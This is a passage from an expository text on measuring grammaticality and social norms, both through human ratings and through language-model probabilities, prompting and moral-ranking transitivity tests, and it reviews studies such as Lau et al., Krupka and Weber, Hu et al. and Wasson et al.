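Lau and colleagues looked at individual slider ratings because a middling average could still come from people who each see sentences as simply good or bad but disagree about which are which. They found that single participants often chose the middle too. To test whether people use the middle of a slider just because it is there, the researchers had people use the same slider to rate how odd or even numbers were, and how fat or thin people in pictures were. Participants rarely chose the middle for numbers but often did for body weight, and the sentence ratings looked much more like those for weight.

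None of this proves that grammar itself comes in degrees. In a 1983 experiment, people rated some even numbers as better examples of even numbers than others, though they presumably knew that a number is either even or not. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that people who are asked a strange question answer a related one instead, such as how typical the number is. In the slider test people mostly didn't do this, so it probably doesn't fully explain why they give sentences graded ratings.

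But a rating also reflects memory load, plausibility and how common the words are, all of which vary by degrees. Suppose every grammatical sentence starts with 7 points and every ungrammatical one with 4, and difficulty subtracts points. The sentence about the letter, the clerk and the firm is grammatical but loses 4 points because it strains memory, which leaves it with 3. "She explained me the problem" is ungrammatical but easy to follow, so it keeps its 4. The ratings are graded, and an ungrammatical sentence scores higher than a grammatical one, even though the grammar in this example has only two categories.

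Lau and colleagues found that when people rated example sentences from a textbook, some that the textbook marked as good scored below some it marked as bad. They accept that a yes-or-no grammar combined with a theory of how people process sentences might explain this. But they object that nobody has yet built such a combination that predicts the ratings as well as their own models, which start from sentence probability.

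The same caution applies to manners. A middling score for kissing at the movies could mean that there is a mild norm against it, that it is permitted but embarrassing to watch, or that people disagree about whether it is allowed.

### What context does to a rating

Surrounding text also changes ratings. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) put 50 Wikipedia sentences through machine translation in the same way to get 250 sentences. One group rated the sentences alone. A second group first read the three sentences that came before each one in the article, and a third group first read three sentences from an unrelated article.

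When sentences were shown with context, their ratings moved toward the middle of the 4-point scale. Bad sentences gained 0.45 points on average and good ones lost 0.08. Because unrelated text had this effect too, the researchers attribute it mainly to the effort of reading. Lapses of attention can only lower a sentence's average if it would otherwise get a 4 from everyone, and can only raise it if the sentence is at the bottom of the scale. Sentences of all kinds also scored higher after related text than after unrelated text.

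Experimenters often put questions about norms in a story. If an act seems less shocking at the end of a long story than in a single line, the details may have excused it, or readers may just have been tired. Testing an equally long story with details irrelevant to the act would help to separate these explanations.

### A grid of behaviors and situations

Psychologists were collecting similar ratings of behavior by the 1970s. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974), 52 undergraduates rated how appropriate each of 15 behaviors would be in each of 15 situations. The behaviors, such as running, kissing, arguing and belching, came from diaries students had kept for a day.

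The answers depended partly on the behavior and partly on the situation, since some situations restrict people more than others do. They also depended substantially on the combination of the two. A related study, Price's *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (1974), found that groups of behaviors were appropriate only in particular groups of situations.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used a larger grid of 37 behaviors and 15 situations. 555 Americans rated the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading averaged 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk.

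Linguists have a standard way to measure the effect of combining two features of a sentence. Schütze and Sprouse give the example of "What did you make the claim that John bought?", which may sound better with "which book" in place of "what". To find out whether the change helps this construction in particular, a researcher also has to make the same change in an ordinary question, "What did you claim that John bought?", and compare the two improvements.

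The same calculation works for noise in public places. The first column of numbers in the table below gives invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. The second shows what the ratings would be if the behavior and the place each had a fixed effect.

| | Rating | Rating with fixed effects only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shouting in a stadium | 8 | 6 |
| Whispering in a stadium | 6 | 8 |
| Shouting in a library | 1 | 3 |
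| Whispering in a library | 7 | 5 |

The overall average is 5.5. Shouting averages 1 point below that and whispering 1 point above. The stadium averages 1.5 points above it and the library 1.5 below. With fixed effects only, shouting in a stadium would therefore get 5.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 6.

The interaction measures how much the place changes the comparison between shouting and whispering:

interaction = (shouting − whispering in the stadium) − (shouting − whispering in the library)

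For the invented ratings, the difference between the two differences is (8 − 6) − (1 − 7) = 2 + 6 = 8. For the fixed effects, it is (6 − 8) − (3 − 5) = 0.

Uneven steps on a rating scale can create a false interaction when people rate shouting worse than whispering in both the library and the stadium, but by different amounts. Uneven steps can't explain the interaction here, because people rate shouting better than whispering in the stadium and worse in the library.

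A test-taker who knew only that whispering is usually more polite and that libraries are stricter would give the answers in the second column. Those answers have a correlation of 0.67 with the actual ratings, even though they rank the stadium behaviors in the wrong order. A fairly high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model understands how norms depend on context. The interaction between behavior and setting is a better test.

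### Paying people to match each other

The economists Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, define a social norm as a shared perception of how appropriate each available action is. They mean what people think one ought to do, not what people usually do. They pay participants to report that shared perception instead of their own opinion.

The 199 participants read about a person who divides $10 with an anonymous stranger. In the standard version, this person starts with all the money and may give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the person may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same 11 final splits, so they work like minimal pairs in which only the action differs.

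Participants rated every action as very or somewhat socially inappropriate, or somewhat or very socially appropriate. The experimenters later picked one action at random, and anyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session earned an extra $5 or $10. They scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Some of the averages were:

| Final split | Standard version | Average | Bully version | Average |
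|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| $10 and $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take nothing | 0.93 |

People judged it mildly appropriate to end up with $6 after giving $4 away, but mildly inappropriate after taking $1. A theory based only on who ends up with what would not predict this difference.

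In principle, everyone could win by always answering "very appropriate". But participants couldn't plan their answers together, so the easiest way to match strangers was to give the answer that everyone would recognize as the norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people might have converged on it simply for being in the middle.

Measuring norms separately from behavior let Krupka and Weber test whether the norms predict what other people do. They assumed that a person values an action as follows:

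value of an action = value of the money it brings + γ × its appropriateness

Here γ (gamma) is how much the person cares about following norms. In several experiments where people divided real money, participants were typically willing to give up about $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

The payment also seems to keep self-interest out of the ratings. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found much the same norms among people who divide the money, people who receive it and people with no stake.

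However, the most common answer can hide smaller shifts. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the method to compare a person dividing money with a language model dividing it on a person's behalf. People rated the model's offers as less appropriate when the recipient could not refuse, but the most common answers stayed the same.

### Your opinion, other people's opinions and what is right

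A linguist usually asks participants how a sentence sounds to them, while Krupka and Weber pay people to predict one another's ratings. The two questions can get different answers. For example, Maya might think it is fine to leave the office at five but believe her colleagues would disapprove. She would rate leaving at five as appropriate if a researcher asked for her own opinion, but as inappropriate if the researcher paid her to match her colleagues' ratings.

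Suppose Maya's colleagues all privately think, as she does, that leaving at five is fine, but each wrongly believes the others object. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey of their own opinions would find no objection to leaving at five, while the matching game would find a clear norm against it. Both results would be accurate, but neither would settle whether leaving at five is right. That might depend on what Maya had promised and who would have to finish her work.

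Strimling and colleagues asked participants for their own ratings, but argue that such ratings are mostly estimates of a shared standard. This is plausible for shouting in a library, and more plausible for grammar, where someone who finds a sentence natural has little reason to think other native speakers don't. It is less plausible where people know they disagree with the shared standard. In the slaveholding society imagined earlier, an opponent of slavery could win money in the matching game by rating help for a fugitive as "very inappropriate" while personally approving of it.

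The wording of instructions can also blur the line between moral wrongs and bad manners. Krupka and Weber told participants that "socially appropriate" actions were also "consistent with moral or proper social behavior", so a low rating on their scale might mean either.

A prediction of what others think also depends on who the others are. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), a study of tipping and punctuality, varied whether participants at a university had to match the response of another participant from the university or of someone with a particular birthplace. A researcher who asks a model what "people" find appropriate hasn't specified whose views the model should predict.

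### Reliability and the limit on a model's score

A measurement is reliable if it gives similar results when someone repeats it. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, using 300 sentences from the *Linguistic Inquiry* study. Some participants judged the sentences once, and others judged the same sentences twice, with a spot-the-difference puzzle in between to make their first answers harder to remember.

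When one person gives two different answers to the same question, the likely causes are inattention or an uncertain judgment. Two people may also differ because they use the scale differently or speak differently. The gap between within-person and between-person reliability therefore shows how much these individual differences matter. The most reliable methods were a 5-point rating scale and one that calculates each sentence's position on a scale from choices between random pairs of sentences.

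Unreliable ratings limit how well any model can score against them. Suppose that each person's rating is the community's true average plus some random error, and that any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5. The reliability of the average of k people's ratings is then

reliability = (k × 0.5) / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.5)

For ten people, this comes to 0.91, the correlation to expect between their averages and those of another ten. A model that predicted the true averages exactly would correlate at √0.91, or about 0.95, with the first group's averages. No model could do better except by luck or by fitting that group's errors. The ratings of one more person from the same community would correlate at only about 0.67 with the group's averages, because one person's ratings contain random errors of their own.

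In the 2020 experiments on context, Lau and colleagues compared one randomly chosen participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlation was about 0.75 for sentences without context. This is the score of a typical individual, though they treat it as one of two upper bounds for models. A model can beat that score without understanding sentences better than people do, because averaging cancels out individual errors.

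Strimling and colleagues collected about 40 ratings for each combination in their grid. The typical standard error, which measures how much an average would vary from one sample of people to another, was 0.32 points on the 0-to-9 scale. A model whose prediction differs from an average by 0.3 points may therefore have made no mistake.

These calculations treat disagreement as random error, but it may not be random. When asked about giving the stranger all $10, 43% of Krupka and Weber's participants answered "very appropriate" and 26% answered "very inappropriate", although they were all trying to match each other's answers. The average rating, 0.18, describes neither group. Linguists may attribute a split like this to noise, to different dialects or to the supposed rule not being part of the grammar. Schütze and Sprouse say the field has no settled way to choose between these explanations.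 If the split comes from two communities with different norms, collecting more ratings will only give a more precise average of the two. A researcher would instead need a separate average for each community, and a separate limit on how well a model could match it.

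## Using sentence probabilities to measure what a model has learned

If a model has learned English grammar, it should generally give acceptable sentences higher probabilities than unacceptable ones. In practice, this test works well on closely matched pairs of sentences but poorly on single sentences. The reasons for that difference also affect whether the method can measure knowledge of social and moral norms.

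### Why a low probability doesn't mean bad grammar

As the example of "vase" and "whale" showed, a grammatical sentence can have a low probability because it contains a rare word or describes something unusual. Lau and colleagues point out that length also affects probability. Joining two grammatical sentences with "and" often makes another grammatical sentence that is far less probable than either.

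Lau and colleagues show that no probability cutoff can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so at most 100 strings can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. Only a finite number of sentences can pass any cutoff above zero, but English has infinitely many grammatical sentences.

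### Correcting for length and rare words

To compare probabilities with human ratings, researchers use a linking function, a formula that turns a sentence's probability into a predicted rating. The best known is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012 for a different task:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words separately)) / number of words

P(words separately) is the probability of getting the same words by drawing each one at random according to how common it is. Subtracting its logarithm corrects for rare words, and dividing by the number of words corrects for length. The figures below are invented and use base-10 logarithms, so −9 means a probability of one in a billion.

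| | "I saw a yak near the monastery" | "I saw cat a" |
|---|---:|---:|
| log P(sentence) | −17 | −9 |
| log P(words separately) | −23 | −11 |
| Difference | 6 | 2 |
| Number of words | 7 | 4 |
| SLOR | 0.86 | 0.50 |

"I saw cat a" is 100 million times as probable as the sentence about the yak, but SLOR ranks the yak sentence higher. The yak sentence is a million times as probable as its words drawn at random, while "I saw cat a" is only 100 times as probable as its words drawn at random.

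Lau and colleagues trained several models on about 100 million words of plain text, with no information about acceptability, and compared the models' sentence probabilities with people's ratings of machine-translated sentences. For the best model, the raw log probability correlated at 0.32 with the average ratings of sentences from the British National Corpus. SLOR raised this to 0.53. A single person's ratings correlated at about 0.67 with the average of everyone else's. On German sentences from Wikipedia, SLOR raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.69.

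On examples from a syntax textbook, though, SLOR lowered the same model's correlation from 0.32 to 0.23. These examples are short and often go wrong at a single word. A much simpler model, which predicted each word from only the one before it, reached 0.45 when the researchers scored each sentence by its least expected word, after correcting for how common that word was.

Later models do better on translated sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which corrected sentence probabilities from recent open models correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.79.

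SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula called MORCELA, which has two adjustable numbers, β (beta) and γ (gamma):

MORCELA = (log P(sentence) − β × log P(words separately) + γ) / number of words

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimated both values for each model, using human ratings of 1,450 sentences from the *Linguistic Inquiry* study. They tested Pythia and OPT, two families of research models that come in many sizes.

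Larger models needed less correction for rare words. Tjuatja and colleagues report that β fell from 0.89 for a Pythia model with 14 million internal numbers to 0.65 for one with 12 billion, probably because larger models make better use of context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but not in a chemistry paper, and a model that uses the context will give the name a reasonable probability there. The researchers also found that Pythia models that were better at predicting rare words in running text generally had lower values of β.

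Dividing by length also turned out to be too strong a correction, because it favors long sentences. The fitted γ was positive for every model, which gives something back to short ones. For the largest Pythia model it was about 11.6, which adds 2.9 to the score of a four-word sentence but only 1.2 to that of a ten-word sentence. (The models actually count word fragments.)

For the largest Pythia models, MORCELA raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.17 over SLOR, to about 0.66. This was still well below the 0.86 correlation between two randomly chosen halves of the human ratings. The improvement over SLOR was greater for larger models, so using only SLOR would underestimate how much the models improve with size. But MORCELA must be fitted to human ratings before it can score anything, and some of its advantage comes from that fitting. The researchers limited this problem by testing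 each formula on sentences they hadn't used to fit it.

### Messages and mistakes

Neither formula corrects for what a sentence means. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a string as the result of two things: how likely anyone is to want to convey that message, and whether they convey it grammatically. After some simplifying assumptions, including that most sentences come out grammatical, their analysis gives roughly:

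log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(mistake)

The message of an ungrammatical sentence is whatever the speaker most likely meant. Since P(mistake) is small, its logarithm is a large negative number, so an ungrammatical sentence should be less probable than a grammatical one, but only if both have the same message.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with eight strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People on Earth seldom have reason to mention several moons. Suppose the message about one moon has a probability of one in a million, the message about several moons one in a billion, and the mistake of dropping an "s" one in 100. The probabilities are then:

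- "The moon emerges": about 1 in 1 million
- "The moon emerge": about 1 in 100 million
- "The moons emerge": about 1 in 1 billion

The ungrammatical string is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence about several moons. A real model, OpenAI's early GPT-2, also gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The two strings convey different messages, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 has failed to learn agreement. A fair test compares "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges".

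Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this analysis and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language. If probability depends on the message as well as the grammar, both sentences in a pair should have low probabilities when their message is unusual and higher ones when it is ordinary. If it depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same very low probability. The researchers found that the probabilities of the two sentences were strongly correlated in both languages. As predicted, the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were less alike. They measured this similarity by how close together another program placed the two sentences in a numerical map of meanings.

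Hu and colleagues also predicted that when people see a large difference in acceptability between the two sentences in a pair, the model should show a large difference in log probability. This held in English and Chinese. In English, the relationship was stronger when the two sentences were closer in meaning, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. They suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little in similarity of meaning, or that the program measuring similarity was less accurate for Chinese.

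The last prediction was that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap heavily once the pairs were broken up and pooled, because the pooled sentences would express many different messages. The researchers measured the overlap by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50%. They tried five scores, including raw probability and SLOR, and none got above 75%. Within pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

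### Whether the comparison is fair

Critics see this overlap as evidence against the whole method. Leivada, Günther and Dentella make this case in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), which responds to a study by Hu and colleagues that reported near-perfect results on minimal pairs. They object that people can judge a single sentence without seeing a better version of it, so giving the model a comparison sentence holds it to an easier standard. They also argue that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they found in the earlier study's data classified only 58% of the sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 60% for another.

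Hu and colleagues reply that their analysis predicts this overlap, because a model that has learned how the world works should give low probabilities to grammatical sentences about unlikely events. They add that a test should suit its subject, since nobody would judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube.

The reply explains why a cutoff on probability fails, but it doesn't establish that a model has the information to judge a single sentence, as a person can. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models do. It used probes, small programs trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. The probes separated single grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fairly well where log probability did not, and their scores correlated only moderately with log probability. The models therefore seem to carry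 information about the grammaticality of single sentences, which their probabilities combine with other factors.

A model's results on minimal pairs can fairly be compared with human results from forced-choice experiments, because people in those experiments also get a comparison sentence. Human yes-or-no answers about single sentences are a less fair basis for concluding that the model is as good as people.

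Sentence probability is also less reliable when the test sentences are unlike the model's usual style. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found that asking a large enough model about such sentences can be more reliable, although researchers disagree about how much to trust the answers.

### Why promises aren't like plurals

In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, comparing the probabilities of "She kept her promise" and "She broke her promise" would not test whether a model has learned the norm of keeping promises. The sentences differ by one word, as in a minimal pair, but both are grammatical and they convey different messages. The difference between their probabilities therefore reflects only how likely people are to report each event. "She opened the door" and "She closed the door" would also differ in probability, although neither involves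 a norm.

An ungrammatical sentence breaks a rule of grammar, but a sentence about a broken promise only describes someone breaking a social rule. A reporter who writes "The minister broke her promise" hasn't done anything wrong. A model can therefore give this sentence a high probability even if it has learned the norm against breaking promises, just as it can with reports of theft.

SLOR can't fix this, because it would correct for how common "broke" and "kept" are in general but not for how often each appears with "promise". That depends on what people do, what they find worth mentioning and which phrases are familiar. MORCELA fits the corrections to each model, but this wouldn't help either, because the corrections are still only for length and word frequency.

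The assumptions behind the grammatical method are also much less likely to hold for conduct. Hu and colleagues assume that most messages are expressed grammatically and that the chance of a mistake doesn't vary much from one message to another. For conduct, this would mean that most acts in the text comply with norms and that violations of different norms appear at similar rates. But crime novels describe many murders, and writers rarely mention a guest who took his shoes off as expected.

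The method works better for norms about speech, because the words themselves can break a social norm just as an ungrammatical sentence breaks a rule of grammar. "Could you pass the salt?" and "Give me the salt" make nearly the same request, but the second can be rude. A researcher could put pairs like this into a letter to a judge and a text to a brother, then check whether the polite version is more probable, relative to the blunt one, in the letter than in the text. The probabilities would still reflect how people write rather than what they approve of. On a forum where insults are routine, an insult might be the most probable reply even though everyone there knows it is rude.

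### Comparing verdicts after a fixed description

For other norms, a researcher can keep the description of the act fixed and compare the words that follow it. For example, the researcher can check whether the model gives a higher probability to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" after "Breaking a promise to a friend is". Because the description is the same for both words, how often people break promises or write about breaking them no longer matters.

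The two words may still differ in how common they are. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Description | "acceptable" | "unacceptable" | "unacceptable" divided by "acceptable" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaking a promise to a friend is … | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise to a friend is … | 3% | 0.1% | 0.033 |

In the first row, "acceptable" may have the higher probability for breaking a promise only because it is the more common word. Comparing the two rows corrects for this, because both words appear in both. The ratio in the last column is 15 times as high for breaking a promise as for keeping one, so the model associates disapproval with breaking a promise.

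A researcher could use the same comparison to test whether a model's judgments depend on the setting. If the model has learned the norm about noise, changing the setting from a stadium to a library should raise the ratio for shouting much more than the ratio for whispering.

This repair leaves several problems. People seldom call something acceptable unless somebody might doubt it. "Eating soup is acceptable" would be odd to write, so "acceptable" may be associated with borderline acts rather than innocent ones. A description can also sound like the start of a report on what other people believe, and the next word then gives their verdict. Finally, the two words account for only 3% of the probability after the first description. Comparing them leaves out the other 97%, which might go to "wrong", "a betrayal" or "sometimes necessary".

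Comparing more than two answers would recover some of this information. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) replaces the two options with ordered scales, which can also show how confident the model is. It applies the scales to practical classification tasks rather than norms, and it too warns that simple comparisons of probabilities can mislead.

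A researcher could also test whether a model predicts disapproval instead of an explicit judgment. After "Tom kept his shoes on in the living room, and his host looked", a model that has learned the norm should give "annoyed" a higher probability than it does when Tom takes his shoes off. Such reactions are probably more common in fiction than explicit judgments are. But hosts also get annoyed for other reasons, such as rain during a barbecue, so the test would need comparison scenes in which something unwelcome happens and nobody breaks a norm.

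The objection about comparison sentences also matters more for social norms than for grammar. A ratio 15 times as high shows that breaking a promise looks worse than keeping one, but not whether breaking it is forbidden, excusable or a little disappointing. A linguist can learn a great deal about a rule from comparisons alone, but someone deciding whether to cancel on a friend needs to know if it would be all right.

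### Testing whether moral choices form a ranking

When a model is asked a question with fixed answers, nearly all the probability goes to those answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave models two short descriptions of wrongdoing and told them to reply only with the number of the morally worse one, "1" or "2". The researchers measured the probability that the reply would begin with each number, rather than collecting written answers. In all five models, the two probabilities added up to at least 98% on average.

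The researchers tested whether the models' choices were transitive, not whether they were correct. If cruelty is worse than cheating, and cheating is worse than disloyalty, then cruelty should be worse than disloyalty. Someone whose choices form a circle can't be following any ranking of the acts from worst to least bad. The basic design came from earlier work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, which found that people's moral judgments were transitive.

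Each description was a single sentence about a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Wasson and colleagues used six groups of descriptions, from most to least serious. In the most serious group, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty). Within each group, the researchers presented all 21 pairs in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets across the five models. They queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026.

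A probability of 60% for one answer isn't a firm choice, so they used three standards of transitivity:

| Test | What a set of 21 choices must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---:|
| Weak | A single ranking matches every choice with a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | A single ranking matches every choice with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from picking a ranking at random from some collection of rankings | 13 of 60 |

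The mixture test allows for a model that reflects several internally consistent moral outlooks. A model can pass the weak test and fail this one. Suppose a model always rates cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, but when comparing cruelty with disloyalty, it rates each worse half the time. Every ranking that fits the first two choices puts cruelty above disloyalty, so no mixture of rankings could produce that even split.

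GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict test in six. DeepSeek passed the weak test in nine sets but the strict test in none. The models' choices were far from random, although Wasson and colleagues emphasize the failures. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, or 0.24%, are transitive, so random choices would almost never pass the weak test. These models passed it 60% of the time.

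A model's tendency to favor one answer can look like a ranking. Suppose a test asks which of two wrongs is worse, and always lists cruelty first and cheating before disloyalty. A model that answered "1" every time would seem to rank cruelty as worst and disloyalty as least bad. If the researcher reversed every pair, answering "1" every time would produce the opposite ranking.

Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the descriptions in each pair. This changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. One of Grok's sets included a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Running over the squirrel ranked worst of the seven acts in one order and sixth in the other, three places below sponsoring the bake sale. The order of cases can also affect people's moral judgments,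 and it remains unsettled whether the effect is larger in models.

Researchers often deal with order effects by averaging. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four ranked violations of physical care at the top and violations of loyalty at the bottom, as most people in the earlier human study did. Yet Gemini hadn't passed the mixture test in any single set, and the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their rankings in the separate sets. Averaging can make a model pass the mixture test but can never make it fail, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. A published ranking of a model's moral values may therefore be an average that the model seldom or never follows in a particular set of choices.

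The averages probably weren't meaningless, though. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that passed the weak test. But it isn't clear that this reflects the principles, because people in every group had rated the violation of physical care as more serious than the violation of loyalty. A model that had learned only how bad people consider each act would produce much the same order without giving any special weight to physical care.

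Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as a minimum requirement for weighing one moral value against another. Passing a test of transitivity wouldn't show that a model's morals are right, since a model that consistently ranked disloyalty above cruelty would also pass. But researchers can run the test without an answer key, so they don't have to assume that the majority of people are correct.

The method only works on models whose developers reveal the probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. They also had to turn off reasoning in the other models, because they could only read the probabilities before a model wrote anything. Other studies have found that models sometimes reach different conclusions when allowed to explain themselves first, so the tested models might give more consistent answers, or different ones, if they reasoned before choosing.

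## Asking models whether sentences are grammatical

Many developers keep their models' probabilities secret, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. When one group of linguists tried this in late 2022 and early 2023, the models did little better than chance. Researchers then argued over whether the poor results were due to the models or the question.

### Eighty sentences and a bias toward "yes"

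Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested OpenAI's davinci2 and davinci3, both versions of GPT-3, and an early ChatGPT. They used 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight constructions such as adverb order and nested clauses. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence.

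The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time. Because exactly half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and share of "yes" answers are enough to work out how often it accepted each kind of sentence:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% |
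| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% |

Davinci3 did very well on grammatical sentences, but only because it accepted nearly every sentence. All three models accepted grammatical sentences somewhat more often than ungrammatical ones, so their answers weren't completely random. Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models may default to yes when uncertain, or that their training text contains far more grammatical English than ungrammatical English. They call both explanations speculation.

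When asked about the same sentence ten times, the models also changed their answers, giving the less common one 1.84 times on average. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were more consistent, and far more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues argue that inconsistency can't be excused in a model, since it doesn't get tired or distracted. But the inconsistency may show only that the models were unsure, because a chatbot normally picks its words at random according to their probabilities. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will answer "no" about twice in ten tries, even though nothing in the model has changed.

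### The same sentences, measured by probability

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a second version of each of the 80 sentences, changing only the feature being tested. They compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two sentences in each pair. Both models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability all or nearly all of the time, except when clauses were nested. People had trouble with nested clauses too, judging only 47% of those sentences correctly.

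More people also called a sentence grammatical when its probability was higher relative to its partner's, with a correlation of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted them. It also counted "themselves" as an error when the word referred to one person, though many English speakers find that use normal.

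Finally, the people and the models had received different instructions. People had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model they tried except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, even when scored with the disputed answer key.

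In their rejoinder, Leivada and colleagues objected to the use of comparison sentences, as the previous chapter described. They also pointed out that more than half of the sentences in the reanalysis were new, and that the reanalysis compared people's answers with models' probabilities, which are different kinds of evidence. They questioned the scoring too, because Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct reply, which no one would expect from a person told to answer C or N. Leivada and colleagues don't say how many replies were like this, so it is hard to tell how much such replies affected the scores.

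The objection about mixing two kinds of evidence weakens the claim that davinci2 and davinci3 judged sentences as people do, but it doesn't support the original conclusion that the models had failed to learn the rules. Davinci3 could hardly have preferred the grammatical sentence so consistently across seven constructions without learning something about grammar, even though it couldn't use what it had learned to answer the question.

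### Why asking can understate what a model knows

To say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model needs to know what "grammatical" means and how to answer in the required form. In their 2025 analysis of sentence probability, Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". Such a model could know as much about sentence structure as any other and still fail the test.

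Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three models from the GPT-3 family and three smaller ones from Google. They compared the probabilities each model assigns to text with the answers it gives when asked. For example, a researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word, or quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities either way.

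The two methods often gave different results, and the gap grew as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the better score. The models also did better when asked to choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" than when asked to judge each sentence alone. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule.

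Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities correspond to what Chomsky called competence, and its answers to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir doubts that the distinction applies to language models. People who misjudge a long sentence may get it right with more time, but Katzir argues that extra time doesn't help a model, so its mistakes show what it doesn't know. Hu and Levy point out that models sometimes correct their mistakes after seeing a few examples or writing out their reasoning.

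Lappin describes a case where example sentences may have helped a model. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that several early models did worse than chance at matching subjects to verbs in long nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noted that people in such experiments receive instructions, but the models had received none. He gave a later model, Chinchilla, two examples first, and even its smaller version did at least as well as people. But Chinchilla was also larger than some of the earlier models, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement.

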